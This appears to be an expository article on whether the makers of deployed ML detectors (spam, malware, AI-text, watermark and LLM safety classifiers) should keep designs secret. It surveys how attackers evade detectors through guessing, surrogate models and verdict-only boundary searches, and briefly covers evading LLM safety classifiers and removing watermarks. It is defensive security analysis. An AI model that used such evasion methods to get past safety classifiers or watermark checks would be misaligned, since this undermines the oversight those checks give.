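# Secrecy and published evaluation in the security of deployed machine-learning detectors

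## What is a deployed detector, and what about it can be kept secret?

A detector is a trained model that scores an input and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Email providers use detectors to filter spam, and antivirus companies use them to stop malware (harmful programs such as viruses and ransomware). Schools and publishers use them to identify machine-written text, and AI companies put them around language models to catch dangerous requests and answers. Unlike most other uses of machine learning, detectors judge inputs from some people who want them to fail. A spammer whose message lands in the junk folder rewrites it and tries again. Security researchers use the term evasion for changing a harmful input so that it gets past the detector but still does the harm it was meant to do. Because of evasion, a detector's builders have to decide how much to reveal about how it works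 and how it performed under attack.

### From input to verdict

A detector first turns the input into features, which are numbers that describe it. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark built from 3.2 million files, describes each Windows program with 2,568 features. These include the file's size, how random its bytes look, whether any of 76 telltale strings or patterns occur in it, what its digital signature looks like, and which warnings come up when software tries to parse it. None of this requires running the program. A model then combines the features into a single score, using learned numbers called parameters. If x is the input, φ(x) its features and f the model with parameters w, the score is s = f(φ(x); w), and the detector flags x when s ≥ t, where t is the threshold.

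SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, calculates scores in a way that anyone can follow by hand. Each rule that a message matches adds or subtracts points, and the filter marks the message as spam if the total reaches a threshold, which is 5.0 by default, according to SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*. In the manual for version 4.0.2, the developers call the default "quite aggressive", suitable for a single user, and advise internet providers to choose a threshold such as 8.0 or 10.0. A message with 6.5 points therefore counts as spam at a threshold of 5.0 but as ordinary mail at 8.0, even under the same rules.

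The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags. The detection rate is the share of harmful inputs that it flags, and the rest are misses. Raising the threshold t lowers both rates, so there are fewer false positives but more misses. In the developers' test at a threshold of 5.0, with the filter's learned component switched off, SpamAssassin's *stats-set1* lists 5,699 false positives among 206,953 good messages (2.75 percent) and 58,060 misses among 417,689 spam messages (13.9 percent). In notes on an older version of SpamAssassin, the developers explain that they look for a threshold with far fewer false positives than misses, because most people mind losing a real message much more than seeing a piece of spam.

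Hyrum Anderson and Phil Roth released a malware model with *EMBER* (2018), the predecessor of EMBER2024. At a strict threshold, it caught about 93 percent of malware with a false positive rate under 0.1 percent. At a looser one, it caught about 98 percent with a false positive rate under 1 percent. Suppose a company receives 10,000 files, of which 100 are malware. At the strict threshold, the model stops 93 of the 100 and wrongly holds up to 10 of the 9,900 harmless files. At the looser one, it stops 98 but wrongly holds up to 99, so up to about half of the files it flags are harmless. These extra false alarms are why many malware tasks need a false positive rate below 0.1 percent, a requirement Joyce and colleagues note.

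The threshold also matters to an attacker because it determines how far the score has to fall, and so how much of the input has to change.

### Four kinds of detector

Malware scanners are usually several detectors in a row. Vendors disclose little about them, so Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, inferred the common design from public information and built an open version of it. The scanner first compares a file with byte patterns from known malware and with a list of known harmless files, which takes hundredths of a second. If nothing matches, a model examines the file without running it and outputs a probability p that it is malware. The scanner passes the file if p ≤ δ, a small number the designers choose, and blocks it if p ≥ 1 − δ. It sends everything in between to a sandbox, an isolated environment where it runs the program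 for several seconds and a second model scores the program's behaviour. With δ at about 0.005, a file passes without the sandbox only if the first model gives it at most about a 0.5 percent probability of being malware. This design saves a great deal of computing, but an attacker who gets p below δ skips the sandbox, a weakness that Ponte and colleagues say designers must weigh against the savings.

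Spam filters range from SpamAssassin's point scoring to Facebook's system, of which *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) gives an inside account. Facebook's system first checks whether a script is behind the action, then whether the account obtained its permissions legitimately, then whether it behaves unlike an ordinary user. A classifier that judges the content itself comes last. Much of the academic work on evading spam filters considers only that final classifier, and assumes it works alone and returns its answer immediately.

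AI-text detectors estimate whether a language model wrote a passage, often from statistical regularities such as how predictable each word is from the words before it. Watermark detectors instead look for a pattern planted by the language model's maker. In one common design, a secret key determines which words are favoured at each step, and the language model chooses those words more often. The detector uses the same key to count the favoured words, and this count gives the score. Evasion here means rewording the text until its score drops while keeping it fit for its purpose.

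Safety classifiers screen a language model's inputs or outputs for dangerous content, such as help with building a weapon. The classifier may itself be a language model, trained to output the probability that an exchange concerns a forbidden subject. An attacker succeeds only if the classifier allows the exchange and the model's answer is usable. An attack therefore fails if the request is so garbled that the model answers with nonsense.

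### What a maker can hide

The first thing that can be kept secret is that a detector exists at all. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system "invisible" when its ordinary users cannot readily tell that it is operating. These users may not know whether, when or why anything happened to their input. At Facebook, a blocked spammer typically cannot tell which layer was responsible, and the response varies. The company may ban the account, remove the post, show a puzzle that only humans are supposed to solve, or wait.

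In *Wild Patterns*, a history of attacks on machine learning, Biggio and Roli (2017) point out that a maker can keep the exact list of features private but can hardly hide their general kind. Everyone knows that a malware scanner examines programs, and an attacker needs some idea of which aspects it examines to change its score at all. For instance, adding code that never executes does nothing against a detector that scores only behaviour. They make the same point about the training data, the labelled examples from which the model learned. An attacker can infer from the task roughly what the examples were, but not which ones were used.

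The model type (decision trees or a neural network, for example) and the parameters are deeper inside the detector. How well a maker can guard the parameters depends largely on where the model runs. An attacker can't get a model on the vendor's own servers unless someone breaks in or leaks it. A model shipped in an antivirus product is on every customer's computer, including the attacker's, so Ponte and colleagues treat extraction as plausible. Some makers publish the parameters. Google, for example, open-sourced Magika, a model that identifies file types and helps Gmail route attachments to the right malware scanner. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) found that Gmail was running the same parameters Google had released.

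A detector's threshold can stay secret even when its parameters do not. In two of the scenarios that Ponte and colleagues test, the attacker has stolen the model but not its thresholds. The attacker has to guess, so they pick the threshold that would give a 1 percent false positive rate on some other collection of files and work towards that. If the guess is wrong, the attacker either stops too early or does more work than necessary.

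*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, allows a defender to keep a small amount of information secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. A random cryptographic key, like the one behind a watermark, can meet both conditions. A feature list meets the first poorly, because replacing it means designing and training a new detector. A threshold meets the second poorly wherever an attacker can submit inputs and see where the verdict changes.

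Last, a maker can hide its test results, including error rates on ordinary inputs, success rates of attacks, and the particular inputs that evaded detection.

### What an attacker may have

Whether any of these secrets protects a detector depends on the attacker. Researchers state their assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can do in a threat model. The attacker usually wants to evade detection, but Biggio and Roli also list attackers who want to make a system useless to its legitimate users or extract private information from it. Attackers also differ in what they can change. Some can tamper with the training data, while an evader controls only the input. In image recognition, researchers commonly limit the attacker to changes too small to notice. That limit makes little sense for malware because, as Nasr and colleagues observe, a file with a thousand altered bytes is still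 malware if it still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues insist on a threat model because, without one, nobody can say what result would disprove a claim of security.

Secrecy is meant to limit one part of the threat model, the attacker's knowledge. Biggio and Roli divide this knowledge into the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the parameters. An attacker who knows all four has white-box access, or full knowledge of the detector. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption but explains that testing under it shows how the system holds up in the worst case. Partial knowledge, often called gray-box, covers a wide range. In NIST's examples, an attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters, or might know the features and have some data resembling the training set.

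Below that, an attacker with black-box access can submit inputs but see only scores or verdicts. Scores help the attacker much more than verdicts do, because a drop from 0.97 to 0.94 after a small change shows that the change helped, even if the verdict is still "malicious". In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), the black-box attacker sees scores and also knows what type of features the detector uses. *Breaking the Black Box* (2026), which concerns 11 real antivirus products, gives the attacker less information. The attacker can query a product repeatedly but sees only whether its verdict is malicious or benign.

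An attacker is worst placed with no contact with the detector before the attack. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone who writes malware for a victim whose scanner they cannot query. Such an attacker can build or obtain a surrogate model to stand in for the hidden detector, prepare the attack on the surrogate, and hope that it also works on the detector. The success of this method, called a transfer attack, depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the detector, which in turn depends on the data the attacker can get. Suya and colleagues track the quality and amount of that data separately.

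These levels are not strictly ordered. An attacker can have knowledge of a system without contact with it, for example by owning a stolen copy of one component without ever having touched the full system. More information also helps only if someone has worked out how to use it. Suya and colleagues compared attacks that received the model's top score with an attack that received only the verdict. The verdict-only attack mostly did better, which suggests that researchers had neglected the top-score setting.

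### Two kinds of disclosure

A detector's maker can disclose two kinds of information, which people often confuse when they argue about "openness". The first is how the detector works, including its features, model, parameters and threshold. The second is how it performed under attack, including who attacked it, what they knew, how much effort they spent and how often they succeeded. A maker can disclose either without the other. After Nasr and colleagues attacked Magika, they helped Google build a defended version, whose protection relies partly on a few details that Google keeps secret. They still reported that a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes of a file succeeded against it 20 percent of the time. Conversely, a developer can post every parameter of a model online and never report an attack on it.

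Error rates on ordinary inputs cannot replace the second disclosure. Independent laboratories already publish detection rates and false alarms for commercial antivirus products, but Ponte and colleagues complain that these comparisons leave out resistance to deliberately altered files. A model's error rate can be much higher on evasive files than on ordinary ones, even when no attacker has targeted that model. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that none of about 70 antivirus products had caught at first. On ordinary test files, their own model gave a random harmless file a higher score than a random malicious one about 0.3 percent of the time. When the malicious file came from the 6,315, this happened about 4.6 percent of the time.

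### The dispute

Carlini and colleagues think it unreasonable to assume that a defence's algorithm will stay secret. They appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except a key, and they would judge a defence by adaptive attacks, which are designed against that particular defence. Relying instead on attackers not knowing how a system works is disparagingly called security by obscurity. Apruzzese and colleagues, several of whom work in industry, counter that attackers often cannot observe production models or even reach them, that any attacker with enough resources will eventually succeed, and that the purpose of a security measure is to increase the resources an attack requires. By that reasoning, a hidden feature list is worth having even if it leaks one day. But secrecy also prevents outsiders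 from testing a defence, and Ponte and colleagues say that it makes systematic evaluation of commercial scanners largely infeasible. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that releasing Magika may have made attacks easier, but say that it also let researchers study a real system and develop a better defence. The disagreement is about how long the hidden parts stay hidden from people determined to find them, and whether defenders or attackers gain more when everyone can examine the system.

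## Does the rule that security should not depend on a secret design apply to learned detectors?

Kerckhoffs's principle comes from *La Cryptographie Militaire*, Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 treatise on military ciphers. One of its six requirements was that a system must not need secrecy and that the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system" (Hall, Mundahl and Park, *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, 2025). In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the idea to computer systems as "open design", the principle that the design of a security mechanism should not be secret.

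The principle concerns what a designer may assume about an attacker, and publishing the design is a further step. Hall and colleagues write that the security field's principles do not require disclosure of every detail. They grant that secrecy can help protect a system when its maker has also built in every known safeguard, because attackers then have to work out the design before they can look for flaws. They warn against secrecy as the main protection because it gives the maker a false sense of security.

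One reason for the warning is that secrets leak. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, applied each of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles to learned models. An insider can leak a hidden model, and anyone who owns a device that runs it can reverse-engineer the software. An attacker with neither inside help nor such a device can often build a working substitute from the model's outputs. Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, explains that a program is harder to hide than a key because a disguised program must still run, whereas encrypted data only has to be unreadable. DVD makers had a similar problem. A player needs the key to play an encrypted disc, so every disc had to carry the key, and the protection lasted only until somebody worked out where it was. A malware model inside an antivirus product is exposed in much the same way,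 because the product has to contain the model in order to run it.

The other reason is that outsiders find flaws. For a long time this rested on the experience of security professionals, and Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, tried to put a theory under it. In their model, hackers choose which system to examine, if any. Good hackers report what they find and bad ones exploit it. Examining an open system costs nothing, while examining a closed one costs something. If n hackers examine the same system, hacker i finds the flaw first with probability

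p_i = w(s_i) / (w(s_1) + … + w(s_n)),

where s_i is the hacker's skill and w increases with skill. A crowd therefore lowers everyone's chances.

Suppose that a flaw is worth 10 to an honest researcher and 100 to a criminal, and that examining the closed system costs 20. The researcher won't examine the closed system even if success is certain. The criminal will if having fewer competitors there raises the chance of being first by more than 20 percentage points. Park and Park prove that with enough hackers, in every equilibrium (a state in which nobody gains by switching), a bad hacker is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in any closed system than in any open one. "Enough" need not be many, because if five hackers are expected to examine a system, the chance that none does is under 0.7 percent. The proof requires that at least some good hackers can examine open systems for free. It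 also covers only the discovery of flaws and assumes that reported flaws get fixed, which is less certain for detectors than for ordinary software.

### Two tests for a legitimate secret

Even cryptographers keep keys secret, so applying the rule requires a way to tell a key from a design. Carlini and colleagues say a key should be easy to replace if it leaks and hard to extract through queries. Their example of a failure is a defence that adds one fixed random vector to a model's output, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the actual one. Randomness drawn afresh for each input passes, provided that the defender assumes the attacker knows its distribution.

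Most of what a detector's maker can hide does badly on these tests.

| Hidden item | Easy to replace? | Safe from queries? | Passes both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature list | No | Only partly | No |
| Parameters | Only by retraining | No | No |
| Threshold | Yes, within a narrow range | No, if the attacker sees verdicts | No |
| Fresh randomness | Yes, automatically | Yes | Yes |
| Watermark key | Yes, for future text | Depends on the scheme | Sometimes |

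Changing a cryptographic key makes a stolen key useless for new messages, but retraining a detector on similar data does not reliably make stolen parameters useless. Papernot notes that different models often make many of the same errors, which is why transfer attacks work. A thief who has last year's parameters therefore still has a good surrogate for this year's model.

A threshold is a single number that a detector's maker can change in seconds. But the choice is limited because each value produces its own false positive rate, and users will tolerate only a few of those rates. An attacker who knows roughly which rates are tolerable can guess the range of the threshold without querying the detector.

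A watermark key is the closest thing a detector has to a cryptographic key. The maker can replace it with a new random one, but text already in circulation still carries the old pattern, so a leaked key exposes that text permanently. Each watermarked passage gives a little evidence about the key, and whether queries reveal the key depends on how the scheme uses it. A sound scheme must prevent an attacker from learning the key by combining evidence from many passages.

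A maker can still hide the feature list or the parameters, but a claim of security should hold even after the attacker has obtained them.

### Where a detector differs from a cipher

A well-designed cipher stays secure when its algorithm becomes public, because an attacker still needs the key to read the message. A detector has no equivalent guarantee, because it makes errors even when nobody is attacking it. SpamAssassin, for example, missed some spam in its developers' own test. An attacker with a complete copy of a detector can find out which messages it misses without alerting the provider, while an attacker with access only to the live system has to send the messages and risk being noticed.

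Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, argue that the principle doesn't transfer simply to machine learning. They had full access to deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users and tried to attack them. Because learning is statistical, they argue, some uncertainty about what a model will do is unavoidable, and a defender who sees an odd result can't easily tell an attack from an unfamiliar but legitimate input. They accept the usual argument for openness, including that it forces designers to build systems that stay secure when their design is known. But in machine learning, they write, releasing a model's architecture and parameters "enables strictly stronger attacks". This is because attackers can use the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input moves the score fastest. An attacker who has a neural network's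 parameters can calculate the gradient exactly, while one who doesn't has to estimate it, generally with many more queries.

Papernot judges the same facts differently and calls the security gained from a secret design quite limited, because leaks and substitute models let attackers get around the secrecy. The two positions are compatible, since an attacker can be strictly better off with the parameters and still manage without them. Saltzer and Schroeder's "work factor" principle addresses how much the secrecy helps by comparing the effort needed to get around a mechanism with the resources of the likely attacker. Papernot complains that most of the recent research on attacks had stopped considering that effort, probably because so much of it dealt with image classifiers, whose inputs an attacker can change instantly and at will.

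The other difference is that learned detectors can be hard to repair. In Park and Park's model, openness helps because good hackers report flaws and somebody fixes them. Evtimov and colleagues found that fixing a model can be slow. Other code in the same system relies on the model's outputs following a certain distribution, which a new model changes. Systems that work on stored outputs must run the old model alongside the new one until enough new data has built up. Weaknesses in deployed models therefore often persist for a long time. Hall and colleagues mention Sam Marks's suggestion that biosecurity may be a better comparison for AI than computer security, mainly because vulnerabilities in both AI and biosecurity are hard to fix. If a maker cannot repair what outsiders find, publicity benefits attackers for as long as the weakness lasts. Evtimov and colleagues had more success, however,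 when they left the main model alone and surrounded it with separate defences that they could update quickly.

Hall and colleagues, who favour transparency, raise a further problem for which they find no parallel in security research. By Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. If a spam filter lowers a message's spam score for containing a phrase common in honest mail, and its maker publishes the rule, spammers will start using the phrase and it will no longer help tell spam from honest mail. Publication can therefore make a detector less useful even if the code contains no mistake. But outsiders who examine a detector without knowing what it measures get a badly incomplete picture, so withholding the measures defeats much of the point of outside review.

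These objections concern publication and do not undermine the principle as a standard for design. Evtimov and colleagues themselves tell practitioners to plan for attackers who know the defences. They list developing models that can "safely be released publicly" as an unsolved research problem.

### Swire: how much does the attacker learn from each attempt?

Whether a hidden detail protects anything depends on what attackers can learn by trying. The law professor Peter Swire built a general account of disclosure around this point. An early draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, contrasts a military base, which nobody expects to reveal where its booby traps are, with software developers, who often have to reveal a great deal about their code before others will trust it. According to the Cybersecurity Wiki's entry on his 2004 article, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps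 Security*, the article opens with the same conflict. It presents two slogans that cannot both be right about the same case, "there is no security through obscurity" and "loose lips sink ships".

Swire weighs how much disclosure helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. The military view fits cases where attackers gain a lot and defenders little, and the open-source view fits the reverse. To decide which case applies, Swire looks at how closely an attack resembles a first attempt. A hidden pit may stop the first soldiers to reach it, but not an army that has watched them fall in. Secrecy therefore loses value as attacks multiply and attackers learn from them and share what they learn. In Swire's model, the variable L stands for how much an attacker learns from each attack. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a blog post on a draft of the article, calls the model semi-mathematical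 because its variables take values of "high" and "low" instead of numbers. In surveillance, the post notes, secrecy helps the defender a great deal, because people who don't know that someone is listening learn nothing from being overheard.

A critic on the Full Disclosure mailing list called the analogies with physical security worthless because computer attacks differ too much from physical ones. But Swire himself uses such a difference to explain why secrecy so often fails in computing. Attackers can easily repeat attacks on software, and they learn something each time.

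Detectors fall all along this scale. A spammer with a mailbox at the target provider can send a message, see which folder it lands in and try again, so L is high and a secret rule will not stay secret for long. An attacker learns less from each attempt at Facebook, where the response to a blocked action varies and may come late. A hidden design may help a good deal against someone who writes malware for a single company and cannot query its scanner, because that person is close to Swire's first-time attacker. For a safety classifier, L depends on whether users can tell that a classifier stopped them, and word of a successful method can spread from one user to thousands. A maker can lower L by giving vaguer or slower feedback, and can reduce the number of attempts by closing accounts. Both measures work without a secret design, but they also help a secret design stay secret for longer.

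Swire's framework does not produce a number, and two people can disagree about whether L is high for a given product. But it does identify things a maker can check, namely how many attempts attackers make and what they learn from each one. Swire later separated the security motive for secrecy from the competitive one, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. The distinction matters because a vendor that wants to keep a trade secret has an incentive to describe it as a security measure, as Park and Park also note.

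### Pavlovic: learning about the attacker

Pavlovic uses game theory to argue against Kerckhoffs's principle. In a game of imperfect information, players hide some data, such as a hand of cards, but know each other's types, meaning their preferences and habits. In a game of incomplete information, the types are hidden as well. A cipher's key corresponds to the hand of cards and its algorithm to the player's type, so Shannon's maxim amounts to the claim that security is a game of imperfect information. Pavlovic thinks that real security is a game of incomplete information, in which a defender does better by studying the attacker's type and obscuring their own.

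In a toy game that illustrates the idea, an attacker and a defender hold territories with borders of equal length and have equal force to spread along them. Each can see the opponent's next move only in areas that their own territory surrounds. A defender who keeps a compact, round territory and pushes back wherever the attacker pushes will lose, because the attacker can surround it and see where it is weakest. A defender who gives up some ground can draw the attacker into an area where the attacker's moves are visible, and wins in the long run. Pavlovic concedes that this works only if the defender starts with enough territory and the attacker keeps advancing into the ground the defender gives up.

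Most of the defender's gain in this game comes from watching the attacker, which a maker can do even when the detector is fully published. The game is therefore a stronger argument for monitoring than for secrecy. Biggio and Roli describe one common monitoring method, the honeypot, a deliberately vulnerable online service that collects new spam and malware for retraining. Pavlovic also warns that profiling attackers produces false positives and advises defenders to set high thresholds to avoid them, which for a detector means letting more attacks through.

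In the other proposal, Pavlovic accepts that attackers will read the code. Some attacks may be easy to run but very hard to invent, and a system could rely on that difficulty. To define the logical distance D(S, A) from a system S to an attack A, Pavlovic takes the shortest programs that turn the code of S into the code of A and measures the running time of the fastest one. A system is logically secure if D(S, A) is large for every attack A. This is a research programme, and Pavlovic does not build such a system. A neural-network detector with public parameters seems a poor candidate, because calculating gradients is a short, general and fast way to get from the model to inputs that fool it. Attacks on ordinary software are also getting easier to invent. Park and Park observe that generative AI has made automated discovery of vulnerabilities far more efficient and opened it to more people.

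### Defences that hide information

Some defences try to keep attackers from learning about a detector even while they probe it. Biggio and Roli classify these as security by obscurity and give four examples: collecting training data at varied times and places, using classifiers that are hard to reverse-engineer, denying access to the classifier or its training data, and randomising the output so that attackers get imperfect feedback. They consider it an open question how much randomisation hinders an attacker who is building a surrogate classifier.

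They are less hopeful about gradient masking, which hides the direction an attacker would follow to change the score, because the attacker can calculate that direction on a surrogate model and use the result against the real one. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested one such defence in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. They searched small regions around test images for altered versions that a classifier would get wrong, and counted an image as vulnerable if at least one search method found such a version. On the undefended classifier, a single run of a gradient-based attack found 92 percent of the vulnerable images, and a plain search over a grid of points found 98 percent. On the defended one, the gradient-based attack found only 63 percent, but the grid search still found 95 percent. The weak spots remained, and the defence had mainly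 made them harder for the gradient-based attack to find.

Fresh randomness passes both of Carlini and colleagues' tests, so it is the most defensible thing on the list to keep secret, but it may not help. Suppose a detector adds random noise before it scores an input, and a harmful input gets through 5 percent of the time. If each try is independent, the chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − 0.95^N. That is 5 percent for one try, 40 percent for ten and 92 percent for fifty. The attacker only has to keep sending the same input, without improving it or understanding the detector. Lucas and colleagues call this the "nag factor", after research on children who keep asking until their parents give in.

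A deterministic detector, which always gives the same input the same verdict, does not have this weakness. Lucas and colleagues compare a randomised defence with a copy of it that draws its noise once and then reuses it. The two are equally accurate on average on a single try. Over repeated tries, the deterministic copy's accuracy stays the same but the randomised one's falls, because a defence that is right with probability p each time is right N times in a row with probability only p^N. The 5 percent calculation does not hold if one harmful input in twenty always gets through and the other nineteen never do, because resending then gains nothing. An attacker can also vary the input, which can work against either kind of detector.

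They confirmed the effect on randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Against an attacker who kept resubmitting, the randomised version did worse than the deterministic one at every number of copies they tried, including the 100 its inventors had used.

Lucas and colleagues then tested whether randomness helps against a white-box attacker by removing it from three published defences. Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of an image, lost almost nothing once the vote included about five copies. A second defence, which nudges noisy images back towards typical ones, performed nearly the same without randomness. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and uses a generative model to clean it up. It classified 88 percent of images correctly under attack with fresh noise, and 67 percent with one fixed noise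 pattern. That 21-point loss is substantial, though Lucas and colleagues emphasise that most of the protection survived. Alternating between two fixed patterns raised the figure to 83 percent, and using three recovered the whole loss, so DiffPure needed only a little variation.

All these experiments used small photographs, and none tested a spam filter or a malware scanner. Lucas and colleagues also accept earlier findings that randomness makes it harder to carry out black-box attacks that query a model and improve the input step by step. Biggio and Roli had this kind of probing in mind. A randomised detector may therefore slow down an attacker who is searching for an input that evades it, but help the same attacker once they have one that works occasionally.

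The balance depends on what happens to an attacker after a failed attempt. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeed on the first try, even with full knowledge of a system, and recommend that systems stop responding after several bad inputs. If a provider closes an account after five blocked attempts, the attacker whose input works 5 percent of the time has about a 23 percent chance of success per account, and needs ten accounts to reach 92 percent.

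## What can an attacker find out about a detector that nobody has described?

Attackers can learn about a detector even if its maker publishes nothing about it. They can guess how it works, practise on a model of their own, send inputs to the detector and note its verdicts, or get hold of the product and take it apart. Each method needs more contact with the detector than the one before. Attackers don't need a full description, because they need only one version of a spam message or malicious program to get through.

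### Guessing

Most recorded attackers seem to guess. Apruzzese and colleagues looked for more sophisticated attacks in the logs of a security company's phishing detector. Phishing pages imitate a real company's website to steal passwords, and this detector used several image classifiers to look for features such as copied logos and login forms. Attackers couldn't see its code. To find out whether it had flagged a page, they would have had to subscribe to the company's product and wait for the page to appear on a blocklist.

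In July 2022, the detector referred 9,174 pages to human analysts because it was unsure about them. Two of the researchers went through about half of these, until they had 100 that looked like attempts to confuse a classifier. Of the 100, 25 changed the way the company's name appeared, 23 blurred the logo, 20 used cropping and 16 left the name out. Phishers have used tricks like these against text-recognition software for decades, and an attacker can think of blurring a logo without knowing a model's parameters.

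Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot prove how anyone made a given page. Their sample also consists of pages on which the detector's result was uncertain, so it would leave out any attack that the detector confidently classified as harmless. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. They searched a database of more than 1,600 AI failures and found two reports under "evasion" and six under "adversarial machine learning". They also quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious feature in common, not calculating the best change to a file. Berlin sees little reason to prioritize calculated attacks while so many ordinary ones already get through.

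### Practising on a surrogate

An attacker who has suitable data can train a surrogate model and test changes on it in private. This requires no contact with the real detector if the training labels come from the attacker's own collection. Researchers call it model extraction when the labels come from the detector's outputs, because the surrogate then copies the detector's judgements, including its mistakes.

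But a surrogate can mislead the attacker. *Learning Machine Learning Part 3* (2022), a post by the security company SpecterOps, describes an attempt to evade three detectors of disguised scripts. The attacker knew the features but not the type of model. They had each detector label 3,000 scripts and trained six kinds of surrogate on the results. The surrogate often classified altered scripts as harmless while the real detector still flagged them, even after many changes. Comparing how well the surrogates worked didn't reveal the type of model either. SpecterOps attributed part of the difficulty to using verdicts instead of scores.

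The spam filter of Proofpoint, an email security company, wrote scores into the headers of emails, the lines of technical information that accompany a message. The model was secret, but outsiders could obtain the scores because some customers' mail servers returned undeliverable messages to the sender with the headers attached. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's catalogue of software flaws, warns that an attacker could collect these scores, build a copycat model and use it to write emails that score better.

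Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the severity at 3.7 out of 10. The company said that the copied score was an intermediate one, which the product did not use directly to block spam, and that it updated its spam rules every five minutes. Most customers also had a newer engine that adjusted its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. Proofpoint advised customers to reject mail for non-existent addresses before it could bounce. It also told them how to switch the headers off and said that doing so would not make the product less effective. A vendor has an incentive to play down a flaw, and neither document gives a figure for how many emails written with the copy's help reached an inbox. Proofpoint's points are still relevant, because a copy of one component soon becomes less useful if the other components change faster than the attacker can copy them.

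### Querying for verdicts

Even an attacker who sees only verdicts can learn a great deal. Take a toy detector with 100 features, which calculates

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀

and flags the input when s ≥ t. The attacker knows the features but not the weights w or the threshold t, and starts with one input that the detector flags and one that it passes. They change the flagged input to match the other, one feature at a time, until the verdict flips. The boundary must then lie between the old and new values of the feature they changed last. A query halfway between those values shows which half contains the boundary, the next query halves the range again, and so on. After ten queries the range has shrunk by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so the attacker knows the position of the boundary to about one part in a thousand.

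Doing this for all 100 features takes about 1,000 queries, provided that each feature can move far enough to change the verdict. If every search starts from the same input, the attacker can also work out the features' relative weights from the distances. A feature that has to move half as far as another to flip the verdict has twice the weight. Using twenty queries per feature, about twice as many, would give a precision of one part in a million.

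A cryptographic key resists this kind of search because a wrong guess doesn't reveal how close it was. Trying every 100-bit key would take 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. But a detector's verdict changes at a boundary, and an attacker who has found one point on each side can narrow down where it is.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, turned this idea into a theory of how much an attacker must learn. They assume that every change makes the input less useful to the attacker. A spammer has an ideal sales pitch xᵃ, and each departure from it has a cost. If aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit, a message x costs

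a(x) = Σ aᵢ|xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|.

The attacker wants the lowest-cost message that the filter passes. Lowd and Meek call its cost the minimal adversarial cost, and ask how many queries an attacker needs to find a message whose cost is close to that minimum.

For a linear detector whose features can take any value, they proved that an attacker can get arbitrarily close to the minimum cost. The number of queries per feature grows only with the logarithm of the precision, as in the toy example. The attacker then needs to change only the feature with the largest weight relative to its cost, because lowering the score by the same amount with any other feature would cost more.

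Many spam filters use yes-or-no features instead, such as whether a word occurs in the message. The halving method fails here, since there is no midpoint between a word's presence and its absence. Lowd and Meek proved that finding out whether a particular feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. Yet the attacker can still evade the filter, as long as every change counts equally. They start from a message that passes and bring it closer to the sales pitch by undoing changes, or replacing two with one, whenever the result still passes. The final message needs at most twice as many changes as the best possible one, and the attacker can find it without working out how the filter treats most of its features.

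They tested the method on two filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The simulated spammer did not have the list of almost 290,000 features and tried only ordinary English words. With a list of the 1,000 most common words, a typical successful run took about 10,000 queries and changed 12 words against one filter, and took 25,000 queries and changed 34 words against the other. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the spammer changed fewer words (10 and 23) but needed 119,000 and 261,000 queries. In 16 percent of the runs against one filter and 28 percent against the other, the spammer never found a starting point.

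These are large numbers for someone who has to send real email. At one message a minute, 10,000 queries take a week and 261,000 take six months. The simulated filters also neither changed nor reacted during the attack. Lowd and Meek expected an attacker who knew the field to need far fewer queries.

Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a 2021 contest in which contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but evaded seven detectors, each of which returned a probability. Four teams got every page past every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning team, two scientists at Kaspersky, relied on a thorough knowledge of how web pages work and made its last submission on day 42, partly because it had waited to see how its rivals did. The person who used 608 queries worked alone and finished on day 12. The team that used almost 10,000 probably automated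 the work and spent little human effort on it. The number of queries is therefore a poor measure of the effort an attack takes, since attackers can make fewer queries by using more skill and time.

Watermark detectors are open to the same kind of search. In *Forgotten Siblings*, Quiring, Arp and Rieck showed that evading a classifier and erasing a watermark are the same mathematical problem, which is to find the smallest change that moves an input across a boundary. Researchers in the two fields had developed similar attacks without noticing each other's work. A company that lets the public check images or text for its watermark also lets attackers check whether they have removed it, even if the key stays secret.

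### A secret profile that passengers could test

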